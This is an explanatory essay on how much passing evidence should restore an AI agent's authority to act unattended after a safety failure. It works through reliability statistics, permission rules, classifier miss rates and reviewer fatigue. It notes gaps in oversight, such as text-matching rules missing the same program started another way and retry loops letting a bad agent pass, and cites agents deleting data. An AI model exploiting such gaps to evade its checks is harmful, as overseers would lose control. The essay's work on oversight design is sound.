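# How much passing evidence should restore an AI agent's authority after a failure

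## The decision and the quantities it depends on

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and choose its next step based on the results. Companies give agents work that staff used to do, and for each kind of action someone decides whether the agent may act alone or needs a person's approval. Sometimes an agent that is allowed to act alone does something harmful in a test. The company withdraws the permission, engineers change the agent, and the changed agent then behaves well for a while. The company must then decide how much good behaviour, and of what kind, is enough to restore the permission.

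### Authority, and how an agent loses it

An agent's authority is the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Authority differs from ability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent can perform an action and has legitimate access to everything the action needs, but the current evidence no longer justifies letting it proceed. An agent that has just failed a safety check is in that position.

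Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, is an example of how users give an agent authority. Its most powerful tool is the shell, a text interface that can run almost any command on a computer. Anthropic's documentation describes three kinds of rule that a user can write for Claude Code. An allow rule lets a matching command run without approval, an ask rule makes Claude Code stop for approval, and a deny rule blocks the command. Claude Code enforces these rules outside the model, so an instruction in the prompt can change which commands the model attempts but not which ones the rules allow. Because the rules match the text of a command, they can miss the same program started in another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and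 that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

A safety check is any procedure that looks for harmful behaviour and ends in a verdict. Some checks happen before an agent starts work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, which counted flags for seriously misaligned behaviour. It also reports alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, has a section on keeping coding agents from destroying data. Other checks run while the agent works, as in Claude Code's "auto mode", where a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions before they take effect.

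Withdrawing a permission can be as simple as adding a deny rule, which Claude Code applies from the agent's next action onward. Authority can also be withdrawn automatically. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto mode pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, and the user has to approve actions again. To restore the agent's authority in this case, the user only has to approve the action on the screen, and auto mode resumes.

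Research proposals set further requirements. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes giving an agent authority skill by skill, in tiers that run from watching to working independently. A skill drops a tier automatically when people have to correct too many of its outputs. It moves back up only when the correction rate has fallen far enough and a person has recorded a new authorisation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) likewise proposes that access end immediately when an agent's reputation score drops suddenly.

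### An invented example

This case and its figures are invented. A company has a software agent that may run shell commands unattended. During a safety check, testers ask it to clear out old build files, and it also deletes files in an unrelated folder. The company withdraws the permission, so a person must now approve every shell command. Engineers modify the agent and ask for the permission back. The company will accept a failure rate of at most one in 100 tasks, and it wants 95% confidence that the agent meets that standard.

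The failure can be fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository, and another tried to change a live database.

### Trials and the failure probability

A trial is one task or action that the agent carries out under stated conditions and that a person or program then marks as passed or failed. In the example, testers might copy the company's file system, tell the modified agent to remove last week's logs from one folder, and compare the files before and after. This tests the model and the surrounding program together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says all such tests do.

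A clean trial is one in which the checker found no safety failure, though one may still have occurred. For example, if the company's testers compare only one drive, they will record a clean trial even if the agent deleted a file on another. Anthropic's guide distinguishes between what an agent reports and the outcome. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

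Ideally, we would know the failure probability *p*, the chance that the agent fails on one task drawn from a stated mix of tasks. Software reliability engineers call that mix, with the frequency of each kind of task, the operational profile. *p* is the sum, over all kinds of task, of each kind's frequency multiplied by the agent's chance of failing on it. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that the concepts of software reliability engineering carry over to language models, even though the modelling gets much harder.

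Suppose that 90% of the agent's tasks involve no deletion and never go wrong, while the other 10% involve deletion and go wrong one time in 20. Then *p* is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, which is within the company's limit. If the same agent moves to a department where 40% of tasks involve deletion, *p* rises to 2%, twice the limit, even though the agent hasn't changed. Zhao therefore insists that anyone making a claim about reliability specify the users and conditions it covers. They also have to specify which failures count, since a badly named file should count for much less than a lost database.

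### The model most answers start from

Testers never see *p*. They see a run of trials, and they need some way to reason from one to the other. The usual starting point is to assume that every trial has the same failure probability *p* and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single trial is clean is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* trials in a row are all clean is

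(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Anthropic's guide gives the case of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts and so has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. The table applies the formula to three agents that the company in the example might be considering.

| Failure probability | 10 clean trials | 50 clean trials | 100 clean trials | 200 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
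| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 1 in 20 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

The company learns very little from ten clean trials, because an agent that fails on one task in 20, five times the limit, will pass all ten more often than not. The same agent would almost never pass all of 100 trials.

According to Zhao, the formula applies only if the testers draw the tasks independently from one operational profile, keep the agent's version fixed, reset the environment between trials and judge the results accurately. There are good reasons to doubt that trials of a real agent meet all these conditions, but nearly every proposed rule starts with the formula and adjusts afterwards.

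### Tolerance, confidence and belief

Tolerance is the highest failure probability per task that the person granting authority will accept, here 1 in 100. An agent exactly at the tolerance that does 100 tasks a week will fail once a week on average, and the chance of at least one failure in any given week is 63%. A company that thinks in failures per year should set its tolerance by dividing the number of failures it will accept in a year by the number of tasks the agent does in a year.

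The test plan's confidence level is one minus the highest chance that an agent worse than the tolerance passes. At 95% confidence, such an agent would pass at most 5% of the time. Putting the tolerance and this 5% into the formula above gives the number of clean trials the company would need. Zhao shows how to word the whole requirement for a customer-support system: accept this version, for one billing conversation, only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a serious failure is below 2.5%. The threshold is hypothetical, but the wording specifies the users, the unit of work, the kind of failure and the strength of evidence. Many real requirements omit at least one of these.

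Calculating the probability that the agent is safe requires a prior, which expresses as probabilities what someone believes about the agent's failure probability before the trials. A 95% confidence level is not that probability, though people often read it that way. The trials turn the prior into a posterior, which is what the person should believe afterwards. Suppose an engineer gives even odds that the modification fixed the problem completely, and thinks that otherwise the agent still fails on one task in ten. An agent that still had the problem would pass all 20 trials about 12% of the time, while a fixed agent would always pass them. After 20 clean trials, the engineer's probability that the problem remains falls from 50% to 11%. A sceptical colleague who started at 90% would correctly arrive at 52% from the same trials, because the two had different priors.

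The highest failure probability that the evidence cannot rule out can be much larger than the forecast chance that the next run will fail. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate both for ten clean runs. At 95% confidence, ten clean runs cannot rule out a failure probability as high as 25.9%. Yet someone who initially considered every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely should put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at 1 in 12, about 8%. The 8% forecast depends on that choice of prior.

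### Two ways to be wrong

The company can make two errors: restoring an agent that is worse than its tolerance, or holding back one that is good enough. Lengthening the test makes the first error rarer and the second more common. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks fails a tenth as often as the company tolerates, yet according to the table it would still fail at least once in a 200-trial test 18% of the time. Anthropic faced the same tradeoff when it built the classifier for auto mode. The strict first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a more careful second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%, although that last figure rests on only 52 cases.

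The harm from an agent's first error depends on what the agent has permission to do. Anthropic grades harm by its coding agent from 0 to 10, where 0 is overwriting a scratch file, 7 is deleting rows from a live database and 10 is leaking a company's entire source code. The harm also depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which keeps the old versions, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work. In high-stakes domains, they would grant access only for the length of a single task, with a person approving it where appropriate.

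Holding back a safe agent slows its work, and Taneja and Weber have measured some of the delay. They had an agent install 53 add-on packages while a gate stopped every action that lacked standing permission. The gate stopped the agent 3.2 times per package. Letting ordinary shell commands through would have reduced that to 0.5.

Holding an agent back also wears down its reviewers' attention. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts they see. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and slipped one plainly dangerous command into each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The exact figure may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces such prompts. Still, a company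 that holds its agent back and relies on tired reviewers is less safe than it may think.

The tolerance depends on how long a command takes to approve and how long a failure takes to repair. If approval takes a minute and repair takes 100 minutes, running unattended saves time on average whenever *p* is below 1 in 100. If a failure destroys a month's work, roughly 10,000 minutes, the break-even point drops to 1 in 10,000. These rough estimates assume the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses most of them, the break-even point is higher. A single company may therefore reasonably set very different tolerances for different permissions. Taneja and Weber suggest 10% for edits to documentation, 5% for ordinary shell commands and 2% for changes to core business code, so the company in the example is stricter about shell commands than they would be.

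### Five answers

Engineers, statisticians and regulators have proposed five kinds of answer to the company's question, several of which can be combined. The simplest is to fix a number of trials in advance and restore the permission only if all of them are clean. A second approach counts the original failure together with the later trials, so that an agent that has failed needs more evidence than one that hasn't. A third also considers what the engineers know about why the agent deleted the files and whether the modification removed that cause. A fourth withholds some permissions however good the agent's record is, usually those for actions that nobody can reverse. The fifth restores authority in stages as the clean record grows, perhaps beginning with commands that the agent proposes and a person confirms.

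## Requiring a fixed run of clean trials

The simplest of the five answers is to require a fixed run of clean trials, known as a zero-failure test plan. The company treats the modified agent as a new one and so sets aside the old agent's entire record, good and bad.

### Why the count starts from zero

The old agent's record describes a program that nobody will run again. Safety engineers have long held that a reliability claim applies to only one version of the software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) write in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that such a claim requires testers to start again after any failure, and after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the earlier data. They distrust these statistics for software generally and present the conditions as obstacles, but a company that wants to use the statistics anyway must meet those conditions.

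Logs from before a change can be weak evidence of what happens after it. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that such logs apply to the changed agent only if everything outside the change stays the same and the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows of the change. In one experiment, their agent ran shell commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and they wanted to know how much harm it would do under a new gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. They couldn't determine this for either of two such gates from a log of 7,200 earlier runs, because the log contained no refusals and so no record of what the agent does after one.

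If the old agent's clean tasks don't count in favour of the modified agent, it is hard to see why the old agent's failure should count against it. The company wants to know whether the modified agent is good enough to run, and has no reason to punish it. A rule that carried the failure forward would also be easy to escape, since the company could switch to a different agent with no record and give it the shorter test. A serious objection is that a patched agent may be more likely to fail than an unknown one, which would make a fresh start too lenient. Even so, a fresh start holds every agent to the same standard.

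### How many trials

Write *p*<sub>0</sub> for the tolerance and *α* for the highest acceptable chance that an agent worse than the tolerance passes. At 95% confidence, *α* is 0.05. The chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, falls as *p* rises. Among all the agents the company wants to keep out, the likeliest to slip through is therefore one only just worse than the tolerance. The plan has to be long enough to stop that agent:

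(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ *α*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) ≤ ln *α*. Because ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln *α* / ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)

The required number of trials is this ratio, rounded up. For the company, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.99 is −0.01005. The ratio is 298.07, so the company needs 299 clean trials.

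When *p*<sub>0</sub> is small, ln(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) is close to −*p*<sub>0</sub>, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*<sub>0</sub>. Conversely, after *n* clean independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Tolerance | Exact count, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Exact count, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
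| 10% | 29 | 30 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |

The approximation slightly overstates the number of trials needed, which is the safer direction for an error. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while cutting the tolerance to a tenth requires ten times as many. If the company used 100 real tasks a week as trials, testing for a tolerance of 1% would take three weeks, and testing for 0.1% would take about seven months.

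A low confidence level makes the run much shorter. One of NASA's routes to certifying a launch vehicle requires 14 consecutive successful flights, which the agency describes as 95% reliability at 50% confidence. This matches the formula, which gives ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5, rounded up to 14. A rocket that fails on one flight in 20 would have nearly an even chance of passing. At 95% confidence, NASA would need 59 flights, which is probably impractical for most rockets.

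The same arithmetic appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the general form: to support a failure probability below 10<sup>−*x*</sup>, an assessor needs 3 × 10<sup>*x*</sup> uses without a failure at 95% confidence, or 4.6 × 10<sup>*x*</sup> at 99%. The standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists 300 failure-free uses for the lowest of its four safety levels and 300,000 for the highest. The company's plan is thus about as demanding as the lowest level. The table is guidance, not a requirement, and Ladkin thinks it a poor guide for non-experts, because the numbers are meaningless unless the tested inputs match future use and the testers detect every failure.

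### The medical origin of the rule, and the exact bound

The rule of three became known through medicine. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell its main example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and also credit a 1981 paper by Louis. In that example, radiologists have long used a contrast agent to make tissue show up on scans, and about 15 patients in 10,000 react badly to it. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients and no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's reaction rate could still be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Showing at 95% confidence that the new agent is no worse would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

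A decade later, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same reminder in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the formula for series of more than 30 patients.

For shorter runs, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound is better. If a test of *n* trials produces *k* failures, the 95% upper bound is the failure probability *p* at which *n* trials would produce *k* or fewer failures exactly 5% of the time. With no failures, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. This gives 25.9% after ten clean trials, compared with 30% from the rule of three, and just under 1% after 299.

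Unlike the rule of three, the exact bound also works for tests with failures. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control programs that learn by trial and error, uses it to calculate that a 5% tolerance at 90% confidence requires 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. The bound also shows why a percentage should be reported with the number of trials. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares two agents with 90% records, one whose reviewers approved nine of ten proposals unchanged and one whose reviewers approved 90 of 100. If the remaining proposals count as failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 39% for the agent with ten proposals and 16% for the agent with 100.

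Statistical software can give a different count from the one in the table. Most packages report a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% of error at each end. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that when there are no failures the lower end is zero, so the upper end carries 97.5% confidence. A company that relied on such an interval would run 368 trials where 299 would do. The extra trials do no harm, but the plan should specify which kind of bound it uses, because testers using different bounds could disagree about whether the agent has finished.

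### What the bound leaves open

After 299 clean trials, the company's 1% bound is only an upper limit. As with the ten clean runs earlier, the forecast chance that the next command goes wrong may be much lower.

Winkler and colleagues show how large the gap can be. In their example, doctors expect the new contrast agent to be about as safe as the old one and think there is a 95% chance that its reaction rate is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, they should put the chance that the next patient reacts at 0.022%. The rule of three gives 1.8%, which is about 80 times higher.

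Treating the bound as an estimate can lead to bad decisions, including incautious ones. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-alarm rate at no more than 0.023%. Using that ceiling as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that the child had the disorder, whereas a realistic estimate of the false-alarm rate gives 5.3%. The company could make a similar mistake when comparing the agent with its staff. If staff damage files on one task in 200, their measured rate of 0.5% looks better than the agent's bound of 1%, even though the agent's actual rate could be lower than theirs.

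Even Ladkin misreads the confidence level, describing 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software has the required property. If a company tests 100 modified agents, each of which fails one task in 90, about four will pass all 299 trials, and all four will be worse than the tolerance. The plan limits how many bad agents pass, but the share of passing agents that are good depends on how often the engineers' repairs work, which the plan doesn't measure.

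The bound also applies to one task at a time, and how risk builds up over many attempts can depend on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous job that has several stages. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. If every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the job within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only ten attempts.

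### The cost to good agents

The company's plan would turn away many good agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks passes all 299 trials only 74% of the time. One that fails once in 200 tasks, which is twice as good as required, passes 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent must fail no more than about once in 2,800 tasks, which is about 28 times better than the standard. This ratio is roughly the same for any small tolerated failure rate.

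The company can restore authority to more good agents, without restoring it to more bad ones, by running more trials and allowing a failure or two. An exact binomial calculation gives the number of trials required.

| Plan at 1% tolerance and 95% confidence | Agent failing once in 1,000 passes | Agent failing once in 200 passes | Agent failing once in 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failures | 74% | 22% | 5% |
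| 473 trials, at most one failure | 92% | 32% | 5% |
| 628 trials, at most two failures | 97% | 39% | 5% |

In theory, the longer plans are clearly better when trials are easy to run, but they are awkward to use after a safety failure. When a trial ends with a deleted folder, engineers will want to find the cause and fix it. The fix produces a new agent, so the count goes back to zero. The longer plans suit a company that is willing to record a failure and continue without changing the agent, which is hard to justify when the failure destroys files.

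### Ten approvals, and what happens when the count resets

Some designers of permission systems use much shorter runs. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that by default raises an agent's authority after three qualifying observations in a row. Each observation is a reading of a score that combines trust, stability and risk. If the observations were pass-or-fail trials, three clean ones would not rule out a failure probability as high as 63%.

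Taneja and Weber criticise a common rule that lets an agent act alone after people have approved ten of its actions in a row. The rule's designers did not derive the number ten from anything. After ten clean approvals, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is still 25.9%, so the run can hardly distinguish an agent that goes wrong a quarter of the time from one that never does. Taneja and Weber propose that the operator choose a tolerance for each class of action and use the formula to calculate the length of the run at 95% confidence.

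| Class of action | Tolerance | Clean approvals needed in a row | Expected approvals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, tests, reading files, managing issues | 10% | 29 | 202 |
| Ordinary shell commands, boilerplate code, screen interaction | 5% | 59 | 392 |
| Core business code, software dependencies, merges, typed input | 2% | 149 | 965 |

Taneja and Weber both work for Pheo, which sells the permission gate they evaluate, so they have an obvious interest in persuading readers that agents need one. But anyone can check their arithmetic, and it reflects badly on their own product. They acknowledge that the gate still uses a default of ten for every class that can earn authority at all. They suggest the tolerances, however, without having surveyed what operators would accept.

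The last column is much larger than the one before it because the counter returns to zero whenever a person rejects an action. Let *E<sub>k</sub>* be the expected number of approvals needed for a run of *k*. To get there, the agent first needs a run of *k* − 1, and then one more action. With probability 1 − *p* that action is clean and the run is complete. With probability *p* it is not, and the agent starts again from nothing. So

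*E<sub>k</sub>* = *E*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + 1 + *p* *E<sub>k</sub>*, which gives *E<sub>k</sub>* = (*E*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + 1) / (1 − *p*).

Starting from *E*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and applying this *n* times produces the formula that Taneja and Weber use:

*E<sub>n</sub>* = (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) / (*p* (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

This counts every action a person reviews, including the rejected ones. For shell commands, with *p* at 5% and *n* at 59, it comes to 392. An agent with that failure rate completes a run of 59 from a fresh start only about one time in 20. On average it fails nearly 20 times before completing the run, and each failure wastes about 17 reviews. In Taneja and Weber's sandbox tests, installing one add-on package produced 2.7 requests for ordinary shell commands, so the reviewer would have to handle requests from roughly 143 installations before they stopped.

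Those totals are for an agent that fails exactly as often as the operator will tolerate. A better agent would complete the run much sooner. One that fails on 1% of shell commands would need about 81 reviews. To complete the company's run of 299, an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would need about 350 trials, compared with about 1,900 for an agent that fails at the tolerated rate.

A bigger problem with the reset than the reviewer's time is that an agent allowed to keep trying will eventually complete a run, whatever its failure probability, as long as it sometimes succeeds. An agent that fails on one shell command in ten, twice the tolerance, gets its 59 in a row after about 5,000 reviews on average. The 5% limit on a bad agent's chance of passing holds only for a single attempt. Unlimited attempts only delay a bad agent. The delay may be long enough to discourage anyone from waiting,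 but the operator no longer has the original 95% confidence.

The company's plan has the same weakness if engineers can ask for another test whenever the agent fails one. Suppose the agent fails on one task in 100 and no modification changes that rate. It has a 5% chance of passing one test, a 22% chance of passing at least one of five and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note that a rule chosen after the evaluator has seen results needs its own calculation of the error rate. One remedy is to decide beforehand how many attempts to allow and divide the 5% among them. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt would need 459 clean trials. Taneja and Weber raise a similar problem for an operator who tests many permissions at once. If 100 permissions all had failure rates exactly at their tolerances, testing each once at 95% confidence would wrongly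 release about five.

They add that every count in their table is a minimum, because an agent's actions on the same files tend to be similar. They also note that counting approved actions partly measures how good the reviewer is.

### Why a company might still prefer a count

Despite these problems, a zero-failure plan is easy to state and to check. The company can tell its engineers before the first trial what the agent has to do. To check the result afterwards, an auditor needs only the tolerance, the confidence level, the date the company fixed the plan and a complete log of the trials. Taneja and Weber considered a Bayesian formula that would have taken reviewers less time and would have lowered the agent's standing after a rejection without erasing its history. They kept the counter partly because anyone can reproduce its decisions from the record by counting.

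The plan also needs no prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when the record is clean. Statisticians have several standard priors for representing ignorance about a failure probability. Winkler and colleagues tried a range of them on ten trials without a failure. The upper bound on the failure probability that held with 95% probability ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending only on the prior. Two assessors who both claim ignorance could therefore look at the same ten trials and reach opposite decisions about the permission.

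Winkler and colleagues conclude that assessors should state what they know instead of using neutral priors. That is good advice for a doctor who has years of data on an older drug. But the people who know most about the company's modified agent are the engineers who modified it, and they are now asking for the permission back. The company may reasonably want a test whose result doesn't depend on how confident those engineers are in their own repair.

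## Keeping the failure on the record

A zero-failure plan ignores the failure that led to the retest. A company can instead count that failure, together with the clean trials before and after it, and calculate how many more clean trials would outweigh it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, did this for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

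### The reactor case

The reactor's operator wanted to show that the software failed on fewer than one demand in 1,000. A demand is a set of sensor readings that requires a shutdown. The target was modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system with no software. The operator had a simulator that could generate realistic demands, and everyone accepted that testers could tell whether the software had handled each one correctly. The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 failure-free demands needed for 99% confidence.

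Nobody would approve a reactor protection system with a known fault, so if the software failed during the test, engineers would stop the test and remove the fault. The regulator proposed to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. He considered this cautious because the software would get no credit for the demands it had handled before failing.

Littlewood and Wright objected that the proposal also ignores bad news. An early failure may be a sign of poor development practices or an over-complicated design, and removing one fault fixes neither problem. They suggested that some doubt should carry over even to a completely new system built by the same team. This answers the argument that an old failure belongs to a program nobody will run again. The company's modified agent is a new version, but the same engineers built it, probably around the same model, and the old failure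 is evidence about both.

### Updating from a uniform prior

Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each test result then changes the prior by Bayes' rule: multiply the prior at each value of *p* by the chance of that result, and rescale so that the total probability is again 1. A clean demand has probability 1 − *p*, so it shifts belief towards low values of *p*. A failure has probability *p* and shifts belief towards high ones. After *N* demands with *r* failures, the posterior is proportional to

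*p*<sup>*r*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* − *r*</sup>.

Statisticians call this a Beta distribution, with parameters 1 + *r* and 1 + *N* − *r*. If the prior is already a Beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, each failure adds one to *a* and each clean demand adds one to *b*.

The requirement is a posterior probability of at least 99% that *p* is below 0.001. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that *p* exceeds a limit *p*<sub>0</sub> equals the chance that *N* + 1 demands would produce *r* or fewer failures if *p* were exactly *p*<sub>0</sub>. With no failures, that chance is 0.999<sup>*N*+1</sup>, which first falls to 1% when *N* is 4,602. With one failure it is

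0.999<sup>*N*+1</sup> + (*N* + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999<sup>*N*</sup>,

which first falls to 1% when *N* is 6,635. Because of the extra demand in the formula, these counts are always exactly one lower than those from the exact binomial bound. The two schools of statistics therefore give nearly the same instructions here, though only the Bayesian can say that *p* is probably below the limit.

The posterior depends on the number of demands and failures but not on their order. Testers find the length of the next test by subtracting the demands already run from 6,635.

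| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The break-even point is demand 2,033. If the software fails earlier than that, the regulator's fresh start is too lenient by this standard. If it fails later, the fresh start is stricter than necessary, because it discards a long clean run. A second failure raises the required total to 8,402 and a third to 10,041. (The paper contains a slip here. For a failure on demand 1,200 it prints 5,335 further demands, but 6,635 − 1,200 is 5,435.)

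Stopping at the first failure makes sense only if the demands arrive in random order. The reactor's testers found it easier to run each type of emergency as a batch, and in that case they had to finish all 4,602 demands before counting failures. The same would apply to the company if its testers ran all the deletion tasks together.

### A rule about the next stretch of work

Littlewood and Wright prefer a different requirement. Someone who is 99% sure that *p* is below 0.001 still can't say how likely the software is to get through a year without failing. The remaining 1% of probability could lie just above 0.001 or close to 1, and the requirement treats these cases alike. They warn that people will in practice act as if *p* were exactly 0.001. Their second rule instead requires a stated chance of no failure in the next *n*<sub>0</sub> demands, averaged over the whole posterior. After *N*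 clean demands, that chance is

(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 1 + *n*<sub>0</sub>),

and if one of the *N* demands failed, it is

*N*(*N* + 1) / ((*N* + *n*<sub>0</sub>)(*N* + *n*<sub>0</sub> + 1)),

which is roughly the square of the first expression. To compare the two rules fairly, they chose requirements for which the first test is again 4,602 demands. One is a 99.01% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands, and another is an 82.2% chance of none in the next 1,000.

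| Failures so far | Total demands: 99% sure that *p* is below 0.001 | Total demands: 99.01% chance of 46 clean | Total demands: 82.2% chance of 1,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 | 19,852 |

Under the second rule, each test is longer than the one before, however late the failure came. If the software fails on the last demand of its first test, it then needs 9,229 − 4,602 = 4,627 failure-free demands to meet the 46-demand requirement, compared with 2,033 under the first rule.

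The reason is that the chance of a failure in the near future depends mainly on the posterior mean of *p*, which is (*r* + 1) / (*N* + 2). The first failure doubles the numerator, so *N* has to roughly double to bring the mean back down. The failed test supplied at most half of that total, so at least another full test is needed. Littlewood and Wright prove that the next test is longer whenever the requirement covers more than one future demand.

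The first rule is less strict because it depends only on how much of the posterior lies above the limit. As results accumulate, the posterior narrows, so its average can be closer to the limit with no more than 1% of the probability above it. Software that passes with no failures in 4,602 demands has an average *p* of 1 in 4,604, while software that passes with one failure in 6,635 has an average of about 1 in 3,319, which makes it 39% more likely to fail on its next demand. A regulator concerned with the next demand has good reason to object to that difference.

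### The company's agent

The company's tolerance is 1% and its confidence level is 95%. Tal, McCollin and Bendell tabulate the exact binomial counts for this case in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems*: 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. If the agent deleted the files on its first trial, it needs 472 more clean trials. If it did so on trial 100, it needs 373. If it did so on trial 174, it needs 299, the same as a fresh start. For any later failure, keeping the failure on the record makes the retest shorter than starting over.

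For the second rule, suppose the agent does 100 tasks a week and the company wants a reasonable chance of a clean week. Starting from a uniform prior, 299 clean trials give a chance of 300/400, or 75%. To get back to 75% after one failure, the company needs 646 trials in total, and after two failures it needs 994. An agent that failed on trial 100 would need 546 more clean trials, or about five and a half weeks' work.

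The company also has to decide which earlier tasks to count. The agent may have run unattended for months before the safety check, and its engineers will want to include thousands of apparently clean tasks. But a task counts as a trial only if it has a pass or fail verdict, and perhaps nobody compared the files before and after those tasks. Including them would make the failure look like a rare event at the end of a long clean run, which is where the first rule is most lenient.

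### What the rules assume about the repair

Both rules assume that the repair left the failure probability unchanged. Littlewood and Wright accept that this is pessimistic if the repair worked, but they defend it because nobody knows how much the removed fault had contributed to the failure rate. They cite Adams's 1984 evidence that the contributions of individual software faults vary by several orders of magnitude and that many are very small. Removing a fault that contributed very little would leave the software almost as unreliable as before. Whether engineers can earn credit by showing what they repaired is a separate question, which depends on evidence from outside the trials.

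They also accept the opposite objection, that neither rule allows for a repair that introduces a new fault, which could make the software worse by any amount. The regulator had proposed a fresh start for this reason, since total ignorance about the repaired version seemed the safest assumption. Littlewood and Wright say that a model of bad repairs would require even more testing than their rules do, but they don't attempt one. The rules are therefore cautious only if the repair did no harm. I would not assume that about an agent whose engineers fixed a deletion error by rewriting its instructions.

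Tal and colleagues, who work on military avionics, agree with the regulator. They restart the count after every fix because the new version is a different product. Their rule is simpler, but it gives the tester no protection against a long series of ineffective fixes.

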